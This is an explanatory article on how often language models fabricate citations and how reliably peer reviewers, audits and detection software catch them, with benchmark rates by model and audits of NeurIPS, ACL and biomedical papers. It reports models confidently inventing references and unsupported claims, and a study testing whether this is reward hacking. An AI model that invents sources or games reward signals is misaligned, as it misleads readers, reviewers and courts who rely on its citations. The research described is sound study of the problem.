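# How reliably expert reviewers catch fabricated citations and invented sources

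## What a fabricated citation is and how one gets caught

A fabricated citation refers to a paper, court case or report that does not exist. Scholars, lawyers and officials cite other works so that readers can trace a claim to its evidence, and most readers trust that the evidence is there. People invented sources before artificial intelligence, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made it easier. A model can write a page of perfectly formatted references in seconds, and some of the works listed may not exist.

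Many of these fabricated citations have got past people whose job was to review the text. The best-documented case is peer review, in which researchers read a paper before a journal or conference decides whether to accept it. At NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious conferences in AI research, three to five experts review each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 invented references that the detection company GPTZero had found in 53 papers from the 2025 conference. Judges, editors, civil servants and the experts whom companies pay to grade AI-written answers face the same problem. It is hard to establish how often any of them notice, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a fake.

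### Kinds of bad citation

A *fabricated reference* is a reference to a work that does not exist. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) searched the reference lists of 56,381 papers from eight conferences in AI and computer security. One NeurIPS 2025 paper cited a 2023 article by Alex Brown and James Wilson, "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. No such article appears in Google Scholar, the computer-science index DBLP or the other major databases. Xu and colleagues take the generic author names and plausible journal as a clear sign that a language model wrote the entry.

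An *altered reference* is a reference to a real work with false details, such as the wrong authors, title, venue or identifier. Sixteen papers at three AI conferences cited "AugMix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real paper is titled "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers and their reviews, returned the wrong title, so authors may have copied it from there or from each other, without a language model being involved.

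An *unsupported citation* names a real work that does not say what the author cites it for, though the bibliographic details are often all correct. For example, in 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a short letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received narcotics. In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung and colleagues (2017) counted 608 later works that cited the letter. Of these, 439 used it as evidence that addiction is rare in patients treated with opioids, and most of the 608 did not mention that the patients had been in hospital.

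An *invented quotation* is a passage attributed to a source that does not contain it. In 2025, for example, a report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government attributed a passage to a Federal Court judgment that does not contain it.

These faults call for different checks. An *existence check* looks up whether the cited work exists as described, and it exposes fabricated and altered references. A *support check* involves reading the cited work to see whether it backs the claim, and it is the only way to expose an unsupported citation. An invented quotation also requires looking inside the source, though searching for the phrase may be enough. Support checks are slower and need the full text. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that on *MisCiteBench*, a collection of 6,350 expert-validated unsupported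 citations, verification was nearly perfect when the cited paper was open to read and fell to between 66% and 80% when it was behind a paywall. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, an audit of 111 million references, consider unsupported citations the more common problem, but research has concentrated on fabricated references, mostly because a lookup can settle whether a reference is real.

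It is not always clear whether a reference is altered or fabricated. One of Ansari's 100 references lists nine power-engineering researchers who did publish together in 2020, but under another title and with a different volume, issue and page range. It could be an altered reference or a fabricated one with borrowed names. Ansari counted it among the 27 that were partly corrupted, and judged another 66 to be invented outright. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a very different breakdown for references taken straight from the models. Among those that failed verification, 58.3% came so close to a real title that the work probably exists, 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles, and only 6% resembled nothing on record. Ansari's references had first gone through authors and reviewers, and the two studies also used different sorting rules. It is hard to say how much of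 the gap each difference explains.

Studies define fabricated citations differently, so their counts shouldn't be compared without checking the definitions. *CiteAudit* (2026) treats a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative source matches all its essential details (title, authors, link, venue and year), so the AugMix entry would count. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, is much stricter. Repeated manual searches must fail and the entry must contain demonstrably false information, so a reference that merely lacks its authors does not qualify. Xu and colleagues separate "ghost" citations, which nobody can trace, from "error" citations, which have wrong details. Zhao and colleagues measure the share of titles that had no match before language models spread and attribute the later excess to the models, without classifying individual references.

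### Why the inventions look right

A model that writes a reference from memory generates it piece by piece, adding what is likely to come next given the patterns in its training data. The format of a reference appears in that data millions of times, as do the prominent names, journals and common title phrases of each field. But the fact that particular people wrote a particular paper may appear only a handful of times. The model therefore gets the format right and fills the gaps with plausible details.

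Niimi (2025) analyzes one fabricated citation in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*. He asked the model GPT-4.1 for papers on a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan and two others in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*, complete with volume and page numbers. The article does not exist, although the journal does, Chitturi and Raghunathan are real marketing scholars, and its title resembles that of a real paper.

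Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from anything else it has learned. They argue that after initial training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share that appeared exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The author list of an obscure paper is a similar kind of fact. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) asked three models for the author lists of 9,108 papers. The names were almost entirely wrong for papers with two citations or fewer, and far more accurate for famous ones. The prompt required names and gave no option to decline, so the error rates probably overstate how often a chatbot would give wrong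 names when free to decline. The finding that accuracy rises with a paper's fame is more reliable than the error rates themselves.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess rather than leave the gap empty because of the tests developers use to judge them. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that signals its uncertainty. When asked for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, three popular chatbots gave three different titles, all plausible and all wrong. Web search gives a model real sources to copy from, but *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found invented web addresses even in the output of systems that had it.

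A reviewer can't tell whether a reference is real from how polished it looks. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write references from memory in eight citation styles and found that the style made no measurable difference to the errors. The models got author names wrong far more often than any other detail, so names are more useful to check than the year.

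### Three steps to a catch

A fabricated reference gets caught only if three things happen. The reviewer has to pick that reference for checking, the lookup has to show that it is false, and the reviewer has to report it. The *catch rate*, the share of all fabricated references present that a reviewer or process finds, is the product:

$$\text{catch rate} = P(\text{picked}) \times P(\text{exposed, if picked}) \times P(\text{reported, if exposed})$$

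Suppose a reviewer looks up 20 out of 100 fabricated references, finds that 18 of them are fake, and reports 9, for a catch rate of 9%. These numbers are illustrative, and no study has measured them. A flawless lookup would raise the rate only to 10%, while looking up twice as many references or reporting every fake found would double it to 18%. Three reviewers who each catch 9% independently would together catch about 25%, but the real total would probably be lower, since reviewers may well skip the same dull-looking entries.

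Most fabricated citations that go uncaught are probably missed because reviewers never choose them for checking. About three quarters of the reviewers whom Xu and colleagues surveyed said they do not check references thoroughly.

Lookups are less reliable than the 90% suggests, and they fail in both directions. Ansari describes a reference to a paper on "few-shot learning" whose number on arXiv, the site where researchers post papers ahead of peer review, leads to a real paper with a different title and authors. Someone who checked only that the link opened a paper would accept the fake reference. Xu and colleagues found a supposed 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips that appears in Google Scholar only because other papers cite it. The journal has no such article, and the volume and page numbers do not fit its records. They suspect it is an internal or restricted document, so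 it may not be a machine's invention. Zhao and colleagues report that such entries, known only from other papers' reference lists, have multiplied since 2024.

A search that returns nothing does not prove that a citation is fabricated. Google Scholar and DBLP searches both found nothing for a 2019 paper by Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane, which exists under a much longer title. Xu and colleagues needed sixteen research assistants and about a month to resolve 2,530 doubtful references.

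Even when someone notices a suspicious reference, they may not report it to the editor. In the same survey, 44.4% of respondents said they would ignore it or only check it privately.

### Four ratios

The catch rate doesn't account for false alarms, so one also needs *precision*, the share of flagged references that turn out to be fabricated. A reviewer who flagged every reference would have a perfect catch rate but very low precision. One who flagged only works by "John Smith and Jane Doe", a pair that turned up in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, would have high precision but miss most fabrications.

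Xu and colleagues' software extracted 2,199,409 references and flagged 2,530. Manual checking found that 603 of the flagged references were untraceable, so precision was 24%, or 29% if the 136 altered references also count as hits. The software wrongly flagged fewer than one sound reference in a thousand, but fakes were so rare that most flags were still wrong.

Xu and colleagues hand-checked 400 of the references the software had passed and found nothing wrong. This result is nearly uninformative about the software's catch rate, because even if it had missed as many fakes as it found, a sample of 400 would still have contained no fakes about nine times in ten.

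Two more ratios describe the text rather than the checker. The *rate per reference* is the share of references that are fabricated, and the *rate per paper* is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference. The 603 untraceable references from these conferences come to about one reference in 3,650, and they appeared in 486 papers, or one paper in 116. The rate per paper is about thirty times higher because a paper in this collection has 39 references on average. Headlines tend to use the rate per paper, but someone deciding how many references to check needs the rate per reference.

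### Why fakes in print are not a catch rate

Both the 603 and Ansari's 100 count only what got past review. If a conference printed 100 fabricated references and its reviewers had stopped 10 others, their catch rate would be 10 out of 110, or 9%. If they had stopped 900 others, it would be 90%. The proceedings would look the same in either case, because they don't include the fakes that reviewers stopped. The printed count shows only that the catch rate was below 100% and that authors submitted at least 100 fakes.

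Ansari concludes from his 100 fabricated citations that peer review includes no effective check on citations. He may well be right, and it is embarrassing that "John Smith and Jane Doe" got past several experts, but he cannot establish his conclusion from a sample of only the fakes that reviewers missed. He says these got through because each combined several disguises, such as a plausible title with a working link. Testing that would require comparing them with fakes that reviewers caught. A rising count of published fakes is also ambiguous, since authors may be submitting more or reviewers may be catching fewer.

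To measure a catch rate, a researcher needs to know how many fakes there were at the start. One way is to plant fakes in a text and count how many the reviewers flag. Another is to obtain manuscripts from both before and after review. Zhao and colleagues had something close to this for arXiv, whose moderators screen submissions. They had 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, as well as the accepted ones. But arXiv does not design its moderation to audit reference lists. A moderator who rejects a weak manuscript also stops its fake references, quite possibly without anyone having checked or reported them. The share of fakes that a process stops can therefore be well above the share that anyone noticed, and the rejected author can still submit the same reference list elsewhere.

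## How often language models invent references

The number of fabricated references a reviewer faces depends largely on where the reference list came from. Published estimates of how often language models invent references range from about 3% of web links to 95% of titles. Most of that variation comes from what the researchers asked for, which model they used, whether it could search the web, and what they counted as an invention.

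In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT, for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. According to the survey of earlier work in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) quotes another 2023 figure of 47% for medical content. Linardon and colleagues later found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder and 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. These models are now obsolete, but newer ones still do worse on obscure subjects.

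### Thirteen models writing from memory

Xu and colleagues, who audited the conference papers, also asked 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for references in 40 fields of computer science. In each prompt, they named a field and a representative paper and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references. They ruled out an empty list and asked for references that were "realistic and credible", which is an unclear way to ask for real ones. Their software searched for each title in DBLP, Google Scholar and the wider web, and counted a reference as invalid if no title it found was more than 90% similar.

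The models returned 331,809 usable references, and 166,876 of them, just over half, failed the search. Xu and colleagues looked up 400 of the failures by hand and confirmed 392. All 400 of the passes they sampled were real. Individual models ranged from 14.23% invalid to 94.93%:

| Model | All references (% invalid) | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 14.2 | 14.7 | 13.8 |
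| GLM-4.5 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 23.5 | 23.8 | 23.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 41.9 | 42.3 | 41.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.8 | 44.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 42.5 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.5 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 71.9 | 75.8 | 68.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 78.6 | 75.8 | 94.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.0 | 80.3 | 79.7 |
| Phi-4 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
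| Hunyuan-A13B | 94.9 | 95.3 | 94.6 |

The software compared only titles. It passed references that paired a real title with the wrong authors, so these rates leave out many altered references. It would also fail a reference to a real paper if the model had garbled the title.

The models had to supply an exact number of references, even if they knew of fewer relevant papers. This is probably not the main cause of the high rates, because the number requested made no consistent difference. But the prompt gave the models no way to decline, whatever the number. Xu and colleagues treat their figures as a controlled baseline, not as an estimate of what happens when people draft real papers.

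### Fields and dates

Averaged over the 13 models, the share of invalid references ranged from 28.80% in computation and language, the field that covers language models, to 80.19% in digital libraries. Individual models varied even more. For DeepSeek's model, 2.6% of references were invalid in computer vision and 52.5% in "other computer science". In hardware architecture, its rate was 8.6%, while Grok 4 Fast's was 99.2%. Claude Sonnet 4 was third best overall, but 97.2% of its references in digital libraries were invalid.

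A field's measured rate of invalid references may also depend partly on the examples in the prompt. Every reference that Grok 4 Fast gave for artificial intelligence was invalid, and Xu and colleagues found that the model had assembled most of them from the prompt's examples.

The claimed year of publication mattered even more than the field. The share of invalid references was 27.61% among those dated 2000 and 98.75% among those dated 2025. Without search, a model has no information about papers published after its training data ends. Papers from shortly before that cutoff have had little time to be mentioned elsewhere, and models recall rarely mentioned papers poorly.

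*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* supports this with an experiment in which ten models without search produced 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Some prompts asked for "recent and influential" work and others for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models invented a larger share of their references when asked for recent work, by 12 to 24 percentage points.

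When Xu and colleagues repeated a prompt, the models tended to return the same real references but different invented ones. Each distinct title among GPT-5's valid references appeared about twice on average, while 96% of the titles among its invalid references were distinct. The models seem to reproduce a fairly stable set of famous papers and generate the other references anew each time.

### What web search changes

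Xu and colleagues found that letting models search for papers did not consistently reduce invented references. The average share of invalid references was 52.65% with search off and 54.78% with it on. The share changed by less than one percentage point for nine of the 13 models and rose by 16 points for GPT-5. Xu and colleagues suggest that the basic limit is the models' knowledge of the literature.

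However, their test of search was weak, as they partly acknowledge. They accessed all the models through a third-party service and used its settings to turn on search and step-by-step reasoning together. They caution that these settings may not have activated the developers' own search tools. The results for nine different models barely changed, which would be strange if search had been working, so many of them probably never searched.

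In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) used the search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their own interfaces. For the research part of the test, they wrote questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them obscure and half famous. They told the models to cite a source for each factual claim and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. A judging program built on a language model then searched for and opened the cited works. For each claim, it checked separately whether the cited work existed and whether it supported the claim.

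With search, the share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates include altered references as well as fabricated ones, and one bad reference can count several times because it may support several claims. On about 120 claims that two postgraduate students also checked, the judge's verdict on the reference matched theirs 97% of the time.

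Fan and colleagues tested search on only two developers' models, but a drop of about four-fifths in both is good evidence that search helps when it runs. The remaining problem is mostly unsupported citations. With search on, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's research claims and 29.5% of Opus 4.5's still went beyond the cited source. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to papers available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A reviewer who gets a text from a model with search should therefore expect fewer invented works, and expect to check more often whether a source supports a claim than whether it exists.

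Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation, because the model's earlier answers are part of its input.

### Deep-research agents and legal tools

Deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports with citations, do not necessarily invent fewer references than chatbots with ordinary search. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* examines web links from two such agents and eight search-enabled models from 2024 and 2025. It counts a link as invented if the link fails to open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, has no copy. By that test, the agents invented 10.7% of their links and the other models 4.8%.

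The agents' average mostly reflects Google's agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep-research mode, which supplied nearly three quarters of the links. It invented 13.3% of its links, while OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search models. Google's agent gave about 113 links per question, so a typical report would contain about 15 invented ones. OpenAI's gave about 41, of which one or two would be invented.

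Some of the models with search may not have copied their links from search results. For four OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o's search version, the archive had no record of any of the dead links. Search results go out of date, so a model that copies them should sometimes cite a page that used to exist, as the Claude models and OpenAI's agent did.

Links are an imperfect test of whether a reference is real. A model can attach an invented address to a real paper, and the fake few-shot learning reference that Ansari found had a working link. The archive also has gaps, so a few genuine pages that are now dead will have been counted as invented.

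There is less evidence for law. Fan and colleagues included legal questions, some in the style of bar exams, but report only a combined rate for them, which counts a claim as faulty if either the reference or its content fails. GPT-5.2 did no better with search (35.6%) than without (33.5%), while Opus 4.5 improved from 44.8% to 33.0% with search. On research questions, the combined rate for Opus 4.5 fell from 84.0% to 29.6%. Search seems to help less in law, though it is unclear how many of the remaining legal faults were invented cases.

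Commercial legal research tools search a database of case law before they answer. Naboulsi quotes hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for them, from a study by Magesh and colleagues that first appeared in 2024. Those rates also include wrong statements of law and unsupported citations of real cases, so the share of invented cases must be lower. The tools may also have changed in the two years since the study appeared.

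### What a request for citations does

Naboulsi asked whether training pushes models to invent references. His hypothesis was *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on a measure while failing at what the measure is meant to assess. An answer full of references looks well sourced to anyone who doesn't look them up, so training that rewards such answers could also reward fake ones. He publicly registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

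He wrote 900 questions, split equally between US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned works with only 2 to 49 citations, and a third had no correct citation. He put them to 12 models with publicly available weights, without search. The models came from three families, each at four stages of training, from a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, to a finished assistant.

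Every model answered every question under four prompts. The first was the question alone. The second included a request for at least two academic citations, and the third added a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth did not mention sources but included a request for an answer as long as the citation prompt would produce.

Naboulsi estimates that 34% of the trained models' answers to the plain question contained at least one fabricated citation, compared with 74% when the prompt asked for citations. Length explains only part of the increase, because asking for a long answer raised the share to about 45%.

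The rate for the three base models instead fell from 9% to under 1%, largely because they mostly stopped citing anything. Naboulsi later added three more models. The rate for trained models still rose, but so did the rate for the new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 48% to 72%, and he does not know why.

He had also predicted that training would raise fabrication most for obscure works, where a real citation is hardest to recall. It did not, and he concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven. The models may instead be following an instruction they cannot carry out honestly. His experiment can't separate the two explanations because he did not change the reward during training.

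The wording of a request affects how often models cite sources. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the ten models gave no formal citations in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for any. Models gave citations in 68% of answers to Naboulsi's plain questions, probably because many of those questions already called for a particular work. Telling the models that uncertainty was acceptable cut that share to 32%.

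#### How far to trust the judging

Naboulsi checked the models' 40,840 citations in two stages. He confirmed 8,860 in bibliographic and legal databases. He then had a language model with web search classify the other 31,980 as real, fabricated or unverifiable. It classified 57.49% of the legal citations as real, 33.69% of the academic ones and 27.19% of the medical ones.

These percentages cover only citations that the databases had failed to confirm, so the medical figure does not mean that models invented 73% of their medical citations. The unconfirmed legal citations probably included more real works, because the academic databases do not cover US case law. A real case went to the judge whenever CourtListener, an online archive of court opinions, failed to match it.

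The judge may also have accepted legal citations on too little evidence. It could not use CourtListener, and it decided 48.50% of the legal citations after a single lookup, compared with 31.83% of the academic ones and 23.10% of the medical ones. It classified 90.23% of those single-lookup legal citations as real. One search can show that a case of that name exists without showing that the volume and page numbers are correct. Naboulsi's rules count a real case name with the wrong volume or page numbers as a fabrication, so he may have undercounted fabricated legal citations. He reports this problem as unresolved.

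The other weakness is that one person, Naboulsi, labelled every citation used to test the judge. He did so without seeing its verdicts, but with no second annotator, it is unclear how often another careful reader would have disagreed with him. In a sample of 150 citations weighted towards fakes, he had labelled as fabricated 78% of the citations that his checking process called fabricated, and the process found 78% of the fakes he had identified. Its typical mistake was to call a real citation fake.

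The judge also changed partway through. The share of citations it called fabricated rose from 37% to 49% and stayed there, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Naboulsi tested whether this could have produced his main results and found little sign that it had. The gap between prompts is therefore more trustworthy than the rates. All the models were open and had no search, so the rates don't carry over to commercial chatbots.

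### Why the figures differ

Xu and colleagues' benchmark and *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* have two models in common, with very different results. DeepSeek V3.1 invented 14% of its references in Xu's benchmark and 29% in the other study, while Llama 4 Maverick invented 46% and 34%. GPT-5 invented 51% of its references in Xu's benchmark, while the smaller GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate in the other study, at 11.4%. The studies used different prompts, fields and matching rules, and it is hard to say which of these mattered most.

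The matching rule alone can greatly change the measured rate of invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* counts a reference as hallucinated if its title, authors and year together score below a fixed similarity threshold, which gives a rate of about 42% across all ten models. But 58.3% of these references had titles close enough to a real one that the work probably exists. Counting those as altered rather than invented would lower the rate to about 17%.

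Studies also differ in how often they mistake a real work for a fake. Xu and colleagues checked the failed references by hand and found that 2% were not invented. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a second check found that 8 of 75 failures (11%) were real. Naboulsi's judge classified as real about 43% of the citations that his databases had not confirmed. A rate based on failed searches alone could therefore be nearly right or far too high, depending on the databases and how well the software searched them.

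The rate also depends on the unit counted. Xu and colleagues report a share of references, Fan and colleagues report a share of claims, and Naboulsi reports a share of answers with at least one fake reference. Naboulsi's figure, like a rate per paper, can be much higher than the rate per reference for the same model.

None of these studies covers the flagship models of autumn 2026. The newest models tested with search are GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models often do better, as GPT-5.2 did compared with GPT-5 in Fan and colleagues' test, but not always. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8% of its references, compared with 48.8% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. We therefore can't assume that current models have lowered the 6% to 7% that Fan and colleagues measured with search.

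## Fabricated references in published papers

Published papers contain far fewer fabricated references than raw model output does, presumably because authors still find most of their sources elsewhere and remove some of the fakes before submitting. Several teams have estimated the share of recent papers with at least one fabricated reference, and their results range from one in 277 in biomedicine to at least one in twenty at two computing conferences. Fields may really differ, but much of the variation comes from how each team searched.

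### Biomedical papers

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. The papers appeared between January 2023 and February 2026 and came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free article archive. The team could verify 97.1 million of the papers' 126 million references.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota research centre, describes how the review checked references. Software looked up each reference's identifier in PubMed and Crossref, two large registries of published work, and compared the record with the details in the citing paper. If the two disagreed, the software filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team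 counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and recorded an error if the work existed but the identifier was wrong.

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one reference in 24,000. In 2023 one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. The rise began in mid-2024, which they note is when papers written with language models should have started to appear, given that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. They do not claim to know the cause, and mention other possible causes, including changes in journal indexing and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core co-authors of 11 papers from 2025 that contained 15 fabricated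 references in total, on subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria.

The software's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 were probably real. The team did not measure what share of fabricated references it caught. The audit also left out every reference without a PubMed identifier, according to a summary in Practical Neurology. A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so a fake could normally enter the audit only if it carried a number belonging to another paper. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' software attached many of these numbers by forcing a match, and that the most blatant fakes are among the references left out. The commenter offers no test of this, but if it is true, 4,046 is a large undercount. Zhao and colleagues audited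 four archives and estimated 146,932 fabricated references for 2025 alone.

Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods. The team had validated the software on 500 records, but she wanted to know how they designed it and corrected its errors. The trend over time is easier to trust than the level in any one year, since the same software processed every year's papers.

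The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Reviews usually have longer reference lists, which would raise a rate per paper even if each reference were equally likely to be fake. One publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. Topaz declined to name the publisher because publishers differ in the number and type of papers that PubMed indexes.

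### What GPTZero found at NeurIPS

GPTZero's list of fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025 is much smaller, but anyone can check it. For *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with the company's software. The software flags any citation it cannot find online, and a person then decides whether AI probably invented it. The company published 100 confirmed cases with a note on each. It also used the analysis to promote its new citation checker, as The Decoder reported in *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*.

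The fakes appear in 51 different papers listed in GPTZero's table, although its heading gives 53 and its text "over 51". Ansari noticed the discrepancy and used the heading's figure. The share of papers affected is about 1% either way, but using 51 raises the average from 1.89 to 1.96 fakes per affected paper, and 47 of the 51 papers have one or two, instead of his 49 of 53.

GPTZero's definition covers references to works that do not exist and references to real works whose authors or titles a model seems to have changed. Shmatko and colleagues exclude obvious misspellings, dead links and missing page numbers, which a person could easily produce. One entry cites a real paper on testing language models' reasoning, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference. Another combines one real paper's title with another's authors, venue and year. About a dozen of the 100 entries have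 a real title, and many of these would count as altered references under stricter rules.

Ansari sorted 100 of these references into five categories. He judged 66 wholly invented and 27 partly corrupted, and he put four in a category for working identifiers that lead to a different paper. Two had unfilled placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", and one combined a likely author with a plausible title for a paper they never wrote. He classified all 100 himself, so nobody has measured how often a second person would agree.

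He assigned each reference both a primary and a secondary category, so his claim that all 100 references combined several disguises follows almost automatically. The individual secondary categories are more informative. In 29 cases, the secondary problem was an identifier that led to another work.

Some of the entries classified as pure inventions may have been meant to cite real works. Ansari uses a reference to "Mineclip", supposedly a method for labelling videos, as an example of total fabrication with a borrowed identifier. The researchers who cited it later told GPTZero that they had meant a real 2021 paper, "Mine your own view", which has the same first author. Someone checking the list could not have known this.

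Ansari also traces an invented reference in a paper on a method called NFL-BA to an earlier preprint with the same error. He suggests that a language model learned the fake reference from the preprint and repeated it. But the preprint's title also begins with "NFL-BA", so it may be an earlier draft of the same paper.

### Searching larger archives

Xu and colleagues audited papers published at eight AI and security conferences from 2020 to 2025. They confirmed 739 untraceable or altered references in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The share of papers affected was 1.61% in 2025, up from an average of 0.89% from 2020 to 2024.

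Because their software compared only titles, it would have missed most of the dozen entries in GPTZero's list that have real titles. But people checked everything it flagged, so few of the 739 should be false alarms.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. The papers contained 741,656 references. To keep the work manageable, the researchers considered only references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, and searched four databases for titles at least 90% similar. They then checked by hand the 4,104 references that had no match, which came from 2,950 papers. They counted a reference as fake if they could find no such work, or if the closest one differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors.

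The number of papers with a confirmed fabricated reference rose from 20 (0.28%) in 2024 to 275 (2.59%) in 2025. EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, had 154 such papers (3.70%), with 105 in the main conference or its companion volume and the rest in workshops and smaller tracks. Sakai and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because their search would have missed, for example, a fake attributed to a medical journal.

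When they checked by hand, only 10% of the papers with an unmatched reference turned out to contain a fake. The unmatched references in the other papers came from badly scanned text, parsing errors and gaps in the databases. The share of papers with an unmatched reference rose from 14% in 2024 to 18% in 2025, while confirmed cases increased more than thirteenfold.

Papers with more unmatched references were more likely to contain a fabricated one. Of the papers with one unmatched reference, 5% contained a fabricated reference. The share rose to 14% with two, 41% with three and 61% with four, and all ten papers with nine or more contained at least one. A scanning error usually affects a single reference, so several unmatched references in the same paper are more suspicious.

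*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reports that 939 of 5,514 citations in survey papers on AI failed an automated lookup. The study attributes 78.5% of those failures to parsing errors and 16.4% to broken links, leaving 5.1%, or about 48 references, that looked truly absent. However, it classified a failure as a parsing error if the title was at least 25% similar to a real one. An invented title made of common technical phrases could easily meet that threshold, so the number of fabricated references may be higher.

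### An audit of computing education

*Testing Our Foundations* audits computing-education papers using the strictest definition of a fabricated reference, which must contain false details as well as fail repeated searches. Denny and colleagues started with 113,588 references from 5,225 papers published since 2021 and matched 39,620 to records in the digital library of the ACM, the main professional society for computing.

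After false matches were removed, 828 matched references had author names that disagreed with the record, and these were classified by hand. In 229 of them, the printed paper was right and the ACM's metadata was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variants of a real reference, and 150 referred to committee reports that people cite in many ways. Only 225 had real problems in the author field, most often a missing author.

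They added 239 references that were attributed to computing-education venues but had no match in Semantic Scholar, another search engine for research papers, bringing the total to 464 candidates. If one person found no credible record for a candidate, a second person also searched. At the field's largest conference, the Technical Symposium, confirmed fakes rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3% of papers.

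These 20 references are very likely fake, but the audit probably caught only a small share of the fakes. Of the 73,968 references that did not match an ACM record, Denny and colleagues examined only the 904 that listed a computing-education venue. They would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal, for example.

### One in a hundred or one in twenty

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports a much higher rate for NeurIPS than GPTZero does. It covers the final versions of accepted papers from NeurIPS, two other AI conferences and the security conference USENIX Security. The researchers' software, RefChecker, compared the papers' references with several databases, then searched the web for any it could not resolve. In 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two "likely hallucinated" references.

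The gap between the two NeurIPS figures is larger than it looks, because GPTZero's 1% includes papers with a single fabricated reference. Only 29 of its 51 papers had two or more, which is 0.6% of the papers it scanned. RefChecker's rate for papers with two or more is about eight times as high.

The main cause may be that GPTZero did not publish everything it found. Shmatko and colleagues write that they discovered "100s" of hallucinated citations, but they list exactly 100. If one in twenty of the 5,290 accepted papers had at least two fakes, there would be more than 500, which is compatible with "100s". GPTZero's 1% is a minimum, and nobody outside the company knows how far it falls below the share its software flagged.

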